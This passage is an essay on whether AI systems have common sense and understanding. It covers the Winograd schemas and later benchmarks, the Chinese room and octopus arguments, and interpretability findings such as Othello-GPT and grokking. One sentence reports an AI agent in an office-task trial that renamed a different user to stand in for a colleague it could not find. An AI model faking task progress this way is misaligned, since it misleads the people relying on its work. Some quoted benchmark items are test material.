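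Levesque also excluded pairs that a program could solve by simple association. One example is "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant", where "they" must mean the women because pills can't be pregnant. In another, a racing car passes a school bus because "it" was going so fast, and a program could pick the car because "racing car" and "fast" often occur together.

Such pairs were hard to write. Davis, who wrote most of the published collection, produced about three an hour and often had to give up on a promising idea. He tried "Tom's books are full of mistakes. Some of them are quite foolish", with "worthless" as the alternative, but "foolish mistake" is a much more common phrase than "foolish book". The standard collection stopped at 285 sentences, and researchers often report results on the first 273.

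Several people warned early on that a program could pass the test without having common sense. In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote to Davis that engineers would find clever tricks for this narrow task and leave the problem of understanding untouched. Another researcher, Ed Hovy, said that a smart graduate student could probably work out how to solve the task.

### How language models passed

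At the only official competition, in 2016, the best of six programs scored 58% on a preliminary round of 60 pronoun questions. Most of the others relied on hand-written knowledge chosen to fit the published examples and did no better than chance on new questions.

Language models made a simpler method possible. A program replaces "it" with each candidate in turn, which gives "because the trophy is too large" and "because the suitcase is too large", and picks the version to which the model assigns the higher probability. Researchers improved the results by training models further on large sets of similar questions. Kocijan built one of the early systems that did much better than chance, as Hovy had predicted.

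The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the 273 sentences, as Kocijan and colleagues report them.

| System | Year | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based program with web searches | 2018 | 57.1 |
| Language model trained from scratch | 2018 | 63.7 |
| GPT-2, without extra training | 2019 | 70.7 |
| BERT, trained further on pronoun questions | 2019 | 72.5 |
| RoBERTa, trained further on 40,000 similar questions | 2019 | 90.1 |
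| GPT-3, without extra training | 2020 | 88.3 |

People scored 92.1% on 143 of these sentences in one study and 86.5% on the full set in another. Programs went from near chance to roughly the human level within about two years.

### Why the test's designers were not convinced

Kocijan and colleagues, who include Davis, Marcus and one of Levesque's early collaborators, concluded that the winning programs had not shown common sense. One reason is that clues remained in the wording. Other researchers found that 37 of the 273 sentences could be solved by simple association. In one, a tree falls through the roof of a house, and the speaker has to get "it" repaired. People often talk about repairing roofs but hardly ever about repairing trees. But these sentences are less than 14% of the set. A program that got all of them right and guessed the rest would score only about 57%, so these clues alone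 can't explain a score of 90%.

A more serious problem is that models' training text may have included the test questions and answers, since the sentences had been online for years and researchers had quoted the trophy example hundreds of times. Yanai Elazar and colleagues also objected that the scoring was too lenient, because a program got credit for one sentence of a pair even if it failed the other. A program that is right on 90% of single sentences, with its errors spread at random, gets both sentences of a pair right only 81% of the time. When Elazar and colleagues corrected for such problems, the performance of existing models dropped significantly. Their study covered models trained specifically on pronoun questions, so the result doesn't directly apply to general models such as GPT-3.

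Even a perfect score on the test would have fallen well short of showing common sense. Knowing that a large object won't fit into a small container also matters for loading a van, following a film and programming a robot, but a model trained to resolve pronouns may be unable to use that fact for anything else. The collection also left out most of everyday life, including nearly all reasoning about what one person thinks another believes. Models that chose the right noun often couldn't pick the correct explanation for the choice. Some researchers had proposed requiring explanations from the start, but the designers decided against it because they saw no clear way to mark the answers. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) notes that free-form explanations would bring back the ambiguity that the test was designed to avoid.

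The designers also admit they were wrong to assume that a machine would need common sense to resolve these pronouns because people use it to do so. This is a good reason not to infer common sense from the score. But a machine that works differently from people doesn't necessarily lack common sense.

### Larger tests and newer ones

WinoGrande, published in 2019, was an attempt to repair the test by making it much bigger. Paid online workers wrote about 44,000 sentences, and a program removed those that simple statistical clues could solve, which left 12,282. The program often removed only one sentence of a pair. Kocijan and colleagues found that 56% of the remaining sentences had no partner, so they lost the main protection of Levesque's design. Some sentences were also poorly written. In one, a waiter can't cover round tables with square tablecloths because the tables or the tablecloths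 "were square". People scored 94%. The best model score rose from 79.1% to 91.3% in about two years, although Kocijan and colleagues saw little progress in common-sense reasoning over the same period.

PIQA, by Bisk, Zellers and colleagues (2020), tests physical common sense. Each question gives a goal and two proposed ways of reaching it. For example, to separate an egg yolk from the white with a plastic bottle, you can either squeeze the bottle, press it against the yolk and release it, or press it against the yolk and keep pushing. The first works because releasing the bottle creates suction. People answered about 95% of the questions correctly and the best models of the time less than 80%, but later models closed most of that gap.

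A successor published in 2025, Global PIQA, has questions in more than 100 languages, written by speakers of those languages. Many of the questions concern local food or customs. Google reported a score of 93.4% for its Gemini 3 Pro that November. Global PIQA reports that models did much worse in some languages with little text online, with gaps of up to 37 percentage points on questions where guessing gives 50%. This suggests that the models' everyday knowledge depends heavily on how much people have written about it.

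SimpleBench, also in use since 2024, uses trick questions with six possible answers. One asks how many whole ice cubes are left in a frying pan after someone has added them over several minutes while an egg is frying. The answer is none, because the ice has melted, but the question includes numbers that can mislead a reader into calculating. Nine people averaged 83.7%, which is only a rough guide to human performance because the sample is so small. The best model at launch scored about 42%. Gemini 3 Pro reached about 76% a year later, and much stronger models have come out since. Li and colleagues' paired scenarios apply Levesque's idea of changing a small detail so that the answer changes, and the best model scored slightly higher on them than the human raters.

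### How far people agree

All these tests treat one answer as the common-sense answer, usually because a small group of people chose it. Kocijan and colleagues illustrate the risk with a schema in which Bob has paid for Charlie to go to college, Charlie behaves as if Bob hadn't, and the reader has to work out which of them is "ungrateful". The schema works in the United States, where college is expensive, but may puzzle readers in a country where it is nearly free.

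In *A framework for quantifying individual and collective common sense*, Whiting and Watts (2024) measured agreement directly by asking 2,046 people about 4,407 claims. Participants said whether they accepted a claim and whether they thought most other people would. A claim counted as common sense to the extent that people agreed about it and knew that they agreed. Plainly worded factual claims about the physical world scored highest. How closely someone's views matched those of others depended little on age or gender and more on skill at reading other people's feelings.

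Whiting and Watts also found that large groups of people share only a small part of what any of them would call common sense. Part of the reason is that small disagreements add up, even when enough people accept each claim for it to count as common sense. If 95% of people accept each claim on a list, and accepting one claim has no bearing on accepting another, only 36% of people will accept all the claims on a list of 20, and fewer than 1% will accept all the claims on a list of 100.

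Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025) then gave the claims to language models. Most of the models agreed with the human majority less closely than the median person did, and some smaller models did better than larger ones. This doesn't necessarily mean that the larger models have less common sense, because a model loses points on this measure for rejecting a popular but false belief, even though its answer is better. The survey also measures opinions on stated claims, so it can't show whether a model would come up with them unprompted.

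These findings weaken the idea of a single human standard, especially for social and moral questions. They matter less for questions like the one about the trophy and the suitcase, because people agree most about plain physical facts. A model that gets those facts wrong is mistaken by almost anyone's standard.

### The argument over moving goalposts

In January 2025, Marcus and Davis argued in *AI still lacks “common” sense, 70 years later* that common sense remained unsolved. They accepted that newer models no longer made the specific mistakes they had found in GPT-3 in 2020, but Davis had found new ones. An OpenAI model gave answers that seemed to assume an astronaut on the far side of the Moon could see the Earth, and that confused the upswing of a pendulum with its downswing. Marcus and Davis wrote that developers can fix any one example, but "examples keep rolling in".

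In one trial, AI agents attempted 175 office tasks, and the best agent finished 24%. One agent wrote plain text into a file whose name showed that it should be a Word document. Another couldn't find the colleague it needed on the company's chat system, so it gave a different user that colleague's name. Many adults also lack the computer knowledge needed to avoid the first mistake. The second is a better example of a lack of common sense, since any adult knows that renaming someone doesn't turn them into another person.

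In *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*, the writer Benjamin Todd describes the same history as a series of failed objections. In January 2020 Marcus published easy problems that GPT-2 got wrong and concluded it was time to invest in different approaches. GPT-3 could solve most of them, and Marcus produced a new list of 15 that it couldn't. If a critic can replace the list whenever a model passes, no result will count against the criticism.

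Scott Alexander questions whether silly mistakes show that a system lacks an ability. In *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling*, he suggests that people don't have a tidy internal model of the world either, and instead rely on messy habits of thought that approximate one when they work well. He put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who did only a little better. Nobody concludes from a child's mistakes that she lacks an essential mechanism and will never acquire it. The comparison is weaker than it looks, though, because a child who makes these mistakes can also do everyday things like find her shoes, while the models of that time had no record of such competence.

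The psychologist Steven Pinker defends Marcus and Davis in *Will future deep learning models with more parameters and trained on more examples...* He sees their questions as a test of whether human language works like GPT-3, not as benchmarks on which their case depends. He takes GPT-3's mistakes as one sign that it doesn't. Another is that GPT-3 needed half a trillion words of training, equivalent to about 10,000 years of continuous speech, whereas children get pretty good at language after three years. This is a reasonable defence of a claim about people, but it gives little support to the claim that machines lack common sense, since Pinker also accepts that a machine can match or exceed a natural system while working differently, as aeroplanes do.

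It can be fair to discount a test after a program has passed it. Hofstadter gave his reasons for discounting one test eight years before any program came close to passing it. Leaked answers would have been a fault in the test even if every program had failed. There is more reason to suspect unfairness when the only objection to a test is that a machine passed it.

Marcus and Davis also made a testable prediction that agents would not work well until there was major progress in common sense, which might require rethinking how AI is done. Since then, agents have become able to finish software tasks that take people days, without a wholesale change of approach. That counts against the prediction for well-defined technical work, but less so for loosely defined work such as Epoch AI's, where models still fell short. To argue that common sense must have improved in the meantime, Marcus and Davis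 would need a measure of it that doesn't depend on how well the agents perform.

New failures alone can't settle the dispute, because anyone who searches long enough will find questions that fool any model, and most people too. The relevant evidence is how often models fail on questions nobody selected for difficulty. Suppose that before each new generation of models, a group writes 1,000 everyday questions by the same method, keeps them secret until the models are tested, and also gives them to ordinary adults, who get 5% wrong. If successive models get 40%, 20% and then 8% wrong on fresh questions, they are acquiring a general ability, however many odd mistakes remain. If they get nearly all the old, published questions right but still fail 30% of the fresh ones, developers are only patching examples, and Marcus and Davis are right.

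The questions should also cover both familiar and rare situations, and test the same fact in different tasks. Levesque argued that learning from examples fails in rare but important cases, such as driving in a white-out, when snow hides everything the driver normally relies on. If he is right, models should match people in common situations and fall far behind in rare ones, and more training should do little to narrow the gap. Using the same fact in different tasks would show whether a model has the knowledge behind the trophy sentence. If it does, it should be able to use that knowledge to plan how to load a van, whereas a model that only has a trick for pronouns will fail.

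The results so far are mixed. The tyre shop errors look like the result of patching, but the gains Yang and colleagues got from training on distractors look like a more general ability. Davis wrote 60 schemas in 2015 and has never published them. Testing current models on them would at least show how well the models do without leaked answers, though only on pronouns.

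## Whether finding patterns can amount to understanding

A critic could object that even a model that passed every new test of common sense had only found patterns. *Can Machines Have Common Sense?*, a 2021 book review in The New Atlantis, argues that a program that labels a photo "coffee cup" doesn't know what a coffee cup is. A person who does also knows that the cup will break if it falls from a window, that it can hold a handful of batteries and that it took no part in the French Revolution. When a draught blows through the room, the person sees at once that the cup can hold down papers. Today's language models can list most of these facts on request, but that doesn't answer the objection. The critic's claim is that detecting regularities differs in kind from grasping meaning, and whether it does depends on what understanding is.

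### Sentences, subjects and reasons

Someone understands the sentence "Mars moves around the Sun in an ellipse" if they know what it says about Mars. Understanding planetary astronomy takes more, because a person has to see how its facts fit together, for instance how a planet's speed depends on its distance from the Sun. Understanding why Mars moves in an ellipse takes an explanation, which Isaac Newton supplied with his law of gravity. Johannes Kepler, who discovered the ellipses decades earlier, understood the sentence and understood planetary astronomy better than anyone else of his time, but he couldn't correctly explain why the orbits have that shape.

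Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, start from the view, shared by many philosophers, that understanding something means grasping the connections between its parts. This grasp lets a person deal with new cases and work out what would have happened if things had been different. A machine could in principle have it, and researchers can test whether one does. Some critics of AI apply a stricter standard, under which the symbols must mean something to the system that uses them.

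### The Chinese room

In the late 1970s, researchers at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories, and some of the researchers claimed that the programs understood the stories. The American philosopher John Searle replied in 1980 with a thought experiment. *Artificial Intelligence Is Stupid and Causal Reasoning Will Not Fix It* (Bishop, 2021) describes and defends it.

Searle imagines himself locked in a room with a rule book in English and three piles of paper covered in Chinese writing, which he can't read. The rules tell him how to match shapes in one pile with shapes in another, and which shapes to pass out of the room. The people outside call the piles a script, a story and a set of questions, and the papers he passes out answers. His answers are as good as a native speaker's. He is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, but he doesn't understand Chinese.

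The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A program works only on the form of symbols.
2. A mind has thoughts that are about things.
3. Working on the form of symbols is never enough to make them about anything.
4. Therefore, running a program is never enough to produce a mind.

The story supports the third premise. But according to the systems reply, Searle is only one part of a system that also includes the rules and the papers, and the whole system may understand Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system, he argued, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

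This answer is less decisive than it seems. The man would answer correctly if someone asked him in Chinese why the hero of the story left the restaurant, but he would say he had no idea if someone asked him in English. His denial shows that the English speaker doesn't understand, which is consistent with the systems reply. The thought experiment also makes the work sound much easier than it is. A network with 100 billion weights needs about 200 billion multiplications and additions to produce one token, and a man doing one a second would need more than 6,000 years. Searle's premises don't depend on speed, but the time required is a reason to distrust an intuition that comes from picturing a man with a book.

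According to the robot reply, a program shut in a room understands nothing, but putting it in a robot with a camera and arms would connect its symbol for "hamburger" to hamburgers. Searle answered that the camera would only send the man in the room more symbols that he couldn't read. But the robot reply is that the symbol is about hamburgers because of how it is connected to them, and that connection exists whether or not the man can read the symbol.

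Bishop adds that Searle could pass out a suitable response to a joke in Chinese without getting the joke or feeling like laughing, and concludes that an essential part of understanding is missing. This conclusion relies on a further premise, that understanding requires feeling. But a person can explain exactly why a joke works without finding it funny, and most people would say that person understood it.

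Searle stipulates that the Chinese room's answers are perfect. His argument therefore gives no reason to expect a machine to misjudge what is relevant, and no test score can be evidence for or against the argument.

### Two more arguments against computation

Bishop claims that computation cannot understand anything, and he offers two further arguments. One, from the physicist Roger Penrose, concerns mathematical insight. Suppose a procedure A contains every method mathematicians have for proving that a computation will never stop. A stops only when it has found such a proof.

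1. Number all the computations that take a single number as input, and call the *k*th one C*ₖ*.
2. Have A examine computation number *n* running on the input *n*. This is itself a computation that takes a single number, so it is somewhere in the list, say at position *k*.
3. Now let *n* be *k*. A is then examining its own run.
4. If this run stops, A has proved that it never stops, which is a contradiction. So it never stops.
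5. We have just worked this out, but A can't report it, because A reports by stopping. So mathematicians can see something that A can't.

The weak point is the assumption that A never makes a mistake. Step 4 depends on it, so mathematicians would have to know that the procedure containing all their own methods is free of error. Penrose therefore concludes that they don't use a procedure they could know to be sound. They might still use one whose soundness they can't establish, or one that sometimes makes mistakes. Penrose has separate arguments against a procedure that nobody could know, and Bishop notes that logicians still disagree about where the main argument fails. The main argument has little force against language models, since nobody claims they are free of error.

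Bishop's own argument, "Dancing with Pixies", is about consciousness. He takes a simple machine of Alan Turing's that cycles through three states, Q1, Q2 and Q3, unless a brake holds it in place. If the brake is on only for the first tick, the machine's states are Q1, Q1, Q2, Q3. A milometer that counts 0, 1, 2, 3 can reproduce this run if we let 0 and 1 stand for Q1, 2 for Q2 and 3 for Q3. With a large enough counter, the same method works for any program once its input is known. Even a rock could serve as the counter, because its physical state keeps changing. So if running a program were enough for consciousness, rocks would be conscious. Bishop finds this absurd and concludes that no program produces consciousness.

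The usual reply is that the counter doesn't run the program, because running a program includes being disposed to respond differently to different inputs. If someone had applied the brake at the third tick, Turing's machine would have stayed where it was, but the milometer would have kept counting. Bishop has argued elsewhere that how a system would have responded to other inputs can't affect what it experiences. Even if he is right, his conclusion is about consciousness, and it applies to understanding only if understanding has to be felt.

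Bishop also predicted that without genuine understanding, machines would remain unable to transfer knowledge between fields. He cited as evidence Microsoft's chatbot XiaoIce, whose average conversation had stayed at 23 turns for years. The prediction has held up poorly, since one language model can now do many kinds of work, but his other arguments don't depend on it.

### The octopus on the telegraph cable

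In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued more narrowly that a system trained only on text can't learn meaning. They defined meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate with them, which usually concerns something outside language. Text contains only the expressions, and they argued that a learner that sees only one side of a relation can't work out the other.

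In their illustration, two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which messages tend to follow which, though it has never seen anything on land. It then cuts the cable and starts answering in place of one islander. The octopus handles small talk well. Then a bear attacks the other islander, who writes that she has some sticks and asks how to defend herself. The octopus can't help, because it has no idea what bears or sticks are.

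The bear example makes the argument vivid, but it also makes it look like a prediction about behaviour. The octopus had overheard only two people, whereas a language model has been trained on survival guides and can give the islander sensible advice. Bender and Koller could reply that the model still has nothing that connects the word "bear" to bears.

A better reply is that what people write depends mostly on what the world is like. Towns near each other tend to appear in the same sentences, for example, so a large enough collection of text contains much of the information in a map. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) mentions earlier work that found a map of the world in the vectors inside a language model. A learner who sees only text can therefore work out a good deal about the world, but perhaps not everything. If everyone had always used "left" for right and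 "right" for left, the texts would be the same except that those two words would be swapped, and a reader couldn't tell from them which side each word referred to.

Many models now also learn from photographs and from whether the code they write passes its tests. Bender and Koller's argument doesn't cover these systems. Extending it to them requires showing that images and test results are also only form, a claim like the one Searle made in response to the robot reply.

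### How a network's states could have meaning

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill replied in 2022 that meaning need not begin with a link to objects, because a concept gets its meaning largely from its relations to other concepts. A person who doesn't connect "bachelor" with "unmarried" hasn't grasped the word, however many bachelors they have met. People use "justice" and "unicorn" meaningfully, although they can't point to either. If this is right, researchers can't tell whether a model has concepts by looking at the kind of data it learned from, and must instead examine how its internal states relate to one another.

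The example of "left" and "right" is a problem for this theory, because swapping the two words leaves all their relations intact. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière offer an account that could solve it. As Beckmann and Queloz explain it, an internal state gets its meaning partly from the history that produced it. Hearts were selected for pumping blood, so that is their function, and a heart that stops pumping is failing at it. Training also selects internal states, keeping those that improve a network's results. A state that training selected for tracking bridges can therefore represent them correctly or incorrectly.

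Researchers at Anthropic found a state of this kind in Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. It is a feature, meaning a direction in the network's internal vectors, that becomes active when the input concerns the Golden Gate Bridge. It responded to descriptions such as "the colored bridge in SF", to text about the bridge in other languages and to photographs, and it became strongly active only for that bridge. When the researchers set the feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model described itself as the bridge instead of answering that it was an AI without a body. The feature therefore also influences what the model says.

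It is less clear whether training selected this feature for tracking the bridge or only for predicting text about the bridge. When all the training material is text, the training history can't settle this, because the two go together. The case that the feature was selected for tracking the bridge is stronger when a model also learns from photographs, or from people who mark factual errors. On Mollo and Millière's account, there is therefore a stronger case that today's models have meaningful states than that the systems Bender and Koller had in mind did.

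### From memorised sums to a rule

A third argument in favor is that a network understands something if it has replaced many separate facts with a compact rule that also covers new cases. Researchers have observed this replacement in a very small network.

Neel Nanda and colleagues trained the network to add numbers modulo 113. Totals wrap around at 113, as hours do at 12, so 55 + 71 gives 13 instead of 126. The network soon got all the training examples right but did badly on sums it hadn't seen, as one would expect if it had memorised the examples. After about 10,000 passes through the training set, its accuracy on unseen sums jumped to nearly 100%, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking.

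When Nanda and colleagues took the network apart, they found that it was adding angles. It represents each number as a fraction of a full turn. The number 55 becomes 55/113 of 360°, or 175.2°, and 71 becomes 226.2°. Together they make 401.4°, which is the same position on a circle as 41.4°, the angle for 13. The network doesn't need a separate step for the wrapping, because a circle wraps by itself. It calculates the position with the formulas that schoolchildren learn for the sine and cosine of a sum, such as:

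cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*

The researchers switched off different parts of the network at different stages of training. They found that the rule had formed gradually while the network still relied on memorised sums. The jump came later, as a penalty on large weights removed the memorised sums. Without such a penalty, the network didn't make the jump.

This result is hard to reconcile with the view that networks only store and recombine fragments of their training data. But it covers only one tiny network and one branch of arithmetic. The network also has no information about what sums are for, and couldn't use its rule to work out what day of the week it will be in 100 days.

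### A board inside the network

In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues published the best-known evidence that a network can build a model of a situation it is never shown. They trained a network called Othello-GPT on records of games of Othello, a board game. The records listed only the square where each disc was placed, and the network was given neither the board nor the rules. In Othello, a player traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of their own, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour several times after it is placed, so the list of moves doesn't directly show who holds each square.

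Othello-GPT almost always produced legal moves. To rule out memorisation, the researchers trained a version without the games that began with one particular opening move, which make up about a quarter of all possible games. It produced legal moves in those games too. They then trained small networks, called probes, to read the state of each of the 64 squares from Othello-GPT's internal activity. The best probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time.

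A complex probe might work out the board position itself instead of reading it from Othello-GPT's activity, so Nanda and colleagues used the simplest kind, which can only add up weighted activity. This kind of probe had failed to identify which squares were black and which were white, but it identified almost perfectly which discs belonged to the player about to move. Researchers also changed the model's internal record of a disc without changing the list of moves. Othello-GPT then produced moves that were legal on the altered board but not on the real one, so its choice of moves depended on that record.

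Nanda and colleagues found that Othello-GPT seemed to rely less on its record of the board in the last few moves, perhaps because simpler rules of thumb are enough when few squares are left. Beckmann and Queloz warn against generalising from a closed world of 64 squares, each in one of three states, to the world people live in.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether networks trained on Othello games would use the board when they learned a new task. They gave every board position an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, and trained each network further on 100 labelled examples. A network that uses the board should give the same label to two sequences of moves that lead to the same position. On this test, where 1 is perfect, a network of the type used in language models scored 0.703, almost the same as the 0.708 scored by an otherwise identical network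 that had not been trained on any games. It was also worse than that network at telling different positions apart, scoring 0.624 against 0.843. The networks tended to confuse positions that allow the same next moves, because they had kept only as much information about the board as they needed to predict moves.

In another experiment, more favourable to the networks, Vafa and colleagues trained them to identify which colour had more discs at each point in a game. A network already trained to predict moves was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one with no earlier training. Learning to predict moves had evidently given the first network information about the whole board that it could use for another task. Together with the probes, this suggests that the network represents the board but doesn't draw on this representation first when it has only a few examples to learn from.

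### Good orbits and bad physics

Vafa and colleagues also repeated the step from Kepler to Newton with a network in place of the astronomers. They simulated planets moving around suns and trained a network with 109 million weights on 10 million such solar systems. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions, even in solar systems it hadn't seen.

They then trained the network further to predict the force on each planet. By Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. A network that had found this law while learning the orbits should need only a few examples, but this one did badly. The researchers had a program search for the formula that best described the network's predictions, and it found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One made the force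 depend on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. When they gave a simple prediction method the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law from its predictions all five times. So the task was possible, but the network hadn't learned what it needed to do it.

Three language models, OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did little better in a smaller test. Each received 450 positions of a planet and ten values of the force, and had to fill in the remaining values. Within one solar system the masses don't change, so anyone who recognised the values as gravitational forces could calculate all the others from one of them. Most of the models' answers were poor. Newton's law certainly appears many times in their training data, but the prompt called the values "outcomes" and never mentioned force. The models may have failed to recognise that the law was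 relevant, as other models failed to recognise that the car had to be at the car wash. The researchers didn't report how physicists do on the same prompt.

Liu and colleagues think the problem was how the orbit network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and made each interval a separate token. At the start of training, the tokens for neighbouring intervals are as unrelated as those for distant ones, so the network has to learn from examples which intervals are close together. It learned this only roughly, which would make it hard to discover a law that depends on the square of the distance. When Liu and colleagues tried to read positions from the network's token vectors, they recovered about 86% of the variation, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds.

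They made three changes. They gave the network exact coordinates instead of tokens, and they added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. With these two changes, it fitted ellipses to the orbits, as Kepler had done. The third change was to let it see only the last few positions. For short time steps, the next position is roughly

next = 2 × current − previous + acceleration × (time step)²

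If a planet has just moved from position 10 to position 12, it would reach 14 next without gravity, but gravity pulls it off this line. A network given a long stretch of the orbit can predict the next position by continuing the curve, without calculating the pull. A network given only the last few positions is much more likely to learn to calculate it, and Liu and colleagues report that theirs formed internal representations of Newton's force.

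This is good evidence that training a network to predict can lead it to an explanatory law, but weaker evidence that a network would find one on its own. Liu and colleagues shortened the network's view because they already knew that Newton's law has this property. Their planets also all orbited the same sun, so the network didn't have to discover how the force depends on mass.

### Correct definitions and wrong examples

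GPT-4o clearly and correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme when asked. But when it had to fill in the missing word in a poem with this scheme, it chose one that didn't rhyme, and when asked whether the word rhymed, it answered that it didn't. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) named such cases after the sham villages that Potemkin is supposed to have built to impress Catherine the Great.

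They argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who can define a haiku can nearly always recognise one, so a teacher need only ask for the definition. If a model can misunderstand in ways that no person does, we can't infer from its correct definition that it can also recognise a haiku.

The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they still failed 40% of the time to produce an example that met certain conditions, and 40% of the time to edit an example correctly. When asked to recognise examples, they were wrong about 27% of the time, where guessing would be wrong half the time. The researchers report this as 55%, on a scale where 100% means guessing.

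The argument depends on people doing much better, but Mancoridis and colleagues didn't test any people. They give examples of mistakes that they say nobody who understood the concept would make. The rhyme is a convincing example, but others are less clear. For instance, many students can define the sunk cost fallacy (continuing with something because of what one has already spent on it) and still overlook it in a story. Some of the test items were posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and experts had to decide which biases the posts showed.

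The researchers also tested whether models gave consistent answers. They had each model produce an example of a concept and later asked it whether the example was correct. On a scale where 0 is perfect consistency and 1 is guessing, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and o3-mini, a model that reasons at length before answering, scored 0.03. In another test, models wrote questions related to ones they had answered correctly, then answered and graded them. o3-mini did worse on this test, scoring 0.66 to GPT-4o's 0.46. The two tests rank these models in opposite orders, which should not happen if both measure whether a model has a coherent grasp of its concepts.

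In one published example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had to name the relationship between two people whose parents' grandfathers were brothers. It correctly answered that they are third cousins but did not accept that answer when grading it, so knowledge it had used in one setting was unavailable in the other. All the models in the study date from early 2025 or before, so we can infer little from the rates about the best current ones. But the study shows that a good definition from a model is weaker evidence of understanding than the same definition from a student.

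### Why the choice may be a false one

These findings bear on different senses of "understanding". The bridge feature and the errors with rhymes concern whether a model grasps the meanings of words and concepts, and so whether it understands a sentence. Othello-GPT's board concerns how the facts of a subject fit together. The orbit experiments concern understanding why something is so, and the network that adds angles comes close to this because it has the rule that determines each sum. Beckmann and Queloz similarly distinguish conceptual understanding, understanding of the state of the world and principled understanding. None of the findings would persuade Searle, because a person with a rule book could do all of these computations by hand without understanding what they were about.

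Anyone who doesn't share his requirement will find it hard to maintain the contrast between patterns and understanding. Kepler's ellipses are a pattern in the positions of planets. Newton's law is also a pattern, but it covers tides and falling apples too, and lets us work out what would happen if the Sun were twice as heavy. We say Newton understood why planets move as they do because he found that particular pattern. A network that arrived at the same law by adjusting weights would have found the same pattern, and it would be odd to say it didn't understand just because it used a different method.

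Patterns also differ in how general they are. A network may store a sentence word for word, or it may learn that "apple" often comes before "pie". Many language models contain a more general mechanism called an induction head. Suppose "Michael Jordan" has appeared earlier in a text and "Michael" appears again. One attention head has already marked "Jordan" as the token that follows "Michael", and another finds the mark and makes "Jordan" more likely. This works equally well for a random string of tokens, so it is a procedure rather than a stored fact, though it is not a principle that explains anything. The rule for adding angles goes further, because it gives the right answer to sums that were not in the network's training data.

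Beckmann and Queloz argue that a single model can contain all these mechanisms, and that different ones can produce its answers to different questions. This fits the car-wash answers, in which the need for the car competed with the short distance. Whether such a model understands car washes therefore has no single answer. It may correctly connect washing a car with bringing it along, but that connection doesn't always determine its response.

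## Whether relevance requires a body, needs or a way of life

A driver who walks to the car wash and leaves the car at home has to go back for it. A language model that recommended the walk loses nothing. Several philosophers and biologists think this difference explains why machines can't judge what is relevant. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. To judge that a fact is relevant is to find that it matters.
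2. Things matter only to a being that has something at stake.
3. A program has nothing at stake.
4. Therefore, a program can copy people's judgements of relevance but can't make any of its own.

If the argument is sound, more data and better training will never change the conclusion, because neither gives a program anything to lose.

### Coping, caring and sharing a way of life

The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who published his first book against AI in 1972, started from how skilled people experience a situation. To someone in a stuffy room, the window stands out as something to open, without their having to list the room's contents and work out which would help. On a cold day, the same person hardly notices the window. Drawing on the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, Dreyfus called this skilled coping. He argued that people who cope this way never face neutral facts that they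 must sort by relevance, and that a program has the frame problem because its designers start it off with such facts.

Some AI researchers responded to this criticism by building robots that reacted directly to their surroundings, without a stored description of the world. In a 2007 paper, "Why Heideggerian AI Failed", Dreyfus objected that such robots responded only to fixed features and couldn't learn that a thing matters in one situation and not in another. He thought that a program would need a model of a body very much like ours, with our needs, pleasures, pains and ways of moving, as well as our culture, to share our sense of what matters. He saw no prospect of anyone building such a model, but this objection is about difficulty and leaves open whether a detailed enough model would work.

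Neural networks don't start from a list of neutral facts, so part of Dreyfus's criticism doesn't apply to them. But any set of examples supports many generalisations, and in 1988 Dreyfus and his brother Stuart argued that a network would generalise as people do only if it shared human needs and emotions and had a humanlike body.

John Haugeland, another American philosopher, said more bluntly that computers "don't give a damn". Lancaster University's *The Prospects for AI* explains that he meant a computer has no sense of self, and so no sense that an experience has diminished or enlarged it. The same notes include a story about a man called Khoja, who sees the moon at the bottom of a well and tries to pull it out with a hook. The hook catches on a rock, then breaks loose, and Khoja falls on his back. He sees the moon in the sky and is proud of having put it back. To get the joke, a reader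 must realise that the moon in the well was a reflection, which takes attention to the situation but no particular concern for Khoja. Haugeland's claim about the self is more relevant to understanding Khoja's pride, and how foolish he would feel if a neighbour explained his mistake.

In the Eurozine interview *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*, Haugeland distinguished his criticism of symbolic language programs from Searle's. Searle argued that the programs wouldn't have understood anything even if they had worked beautifully, whereas Haugeland was trying to explain why they hadn't worked. If part of his explanation was that the programs didn't care, today's language models are a problem for it, because they follow stories far better than those programs did and presumably care no more. Haugeland's defenders could say that the models don't really follow the stories, but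 they would then be making Searle's argument instead of his.

Boden's suggestion that relevance may be rooted in a form of life comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein, who wrote that if a lion could talk, we couldn't understand it. He thought words get their meaning from what people do together. "I promise", for instance, means what it does because people rely on promises and blame those who break them. A lion takes no part in this. A language model, unlike the lion, has our language, but it doesn't live as we do either.

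Wittgenstein's remark that we could not understand a talking lion is open to doubt. Lions get hungry, protect their young and avoid injury, so we might understand a good deal of what one told us. People can also learn what matters in lives they have never led. A historian who has never been challenged to a duel can tell which remark would have provoked one in 1800. But she can draw on her own experience of being insulted, while a language model has only what people have written about insults.

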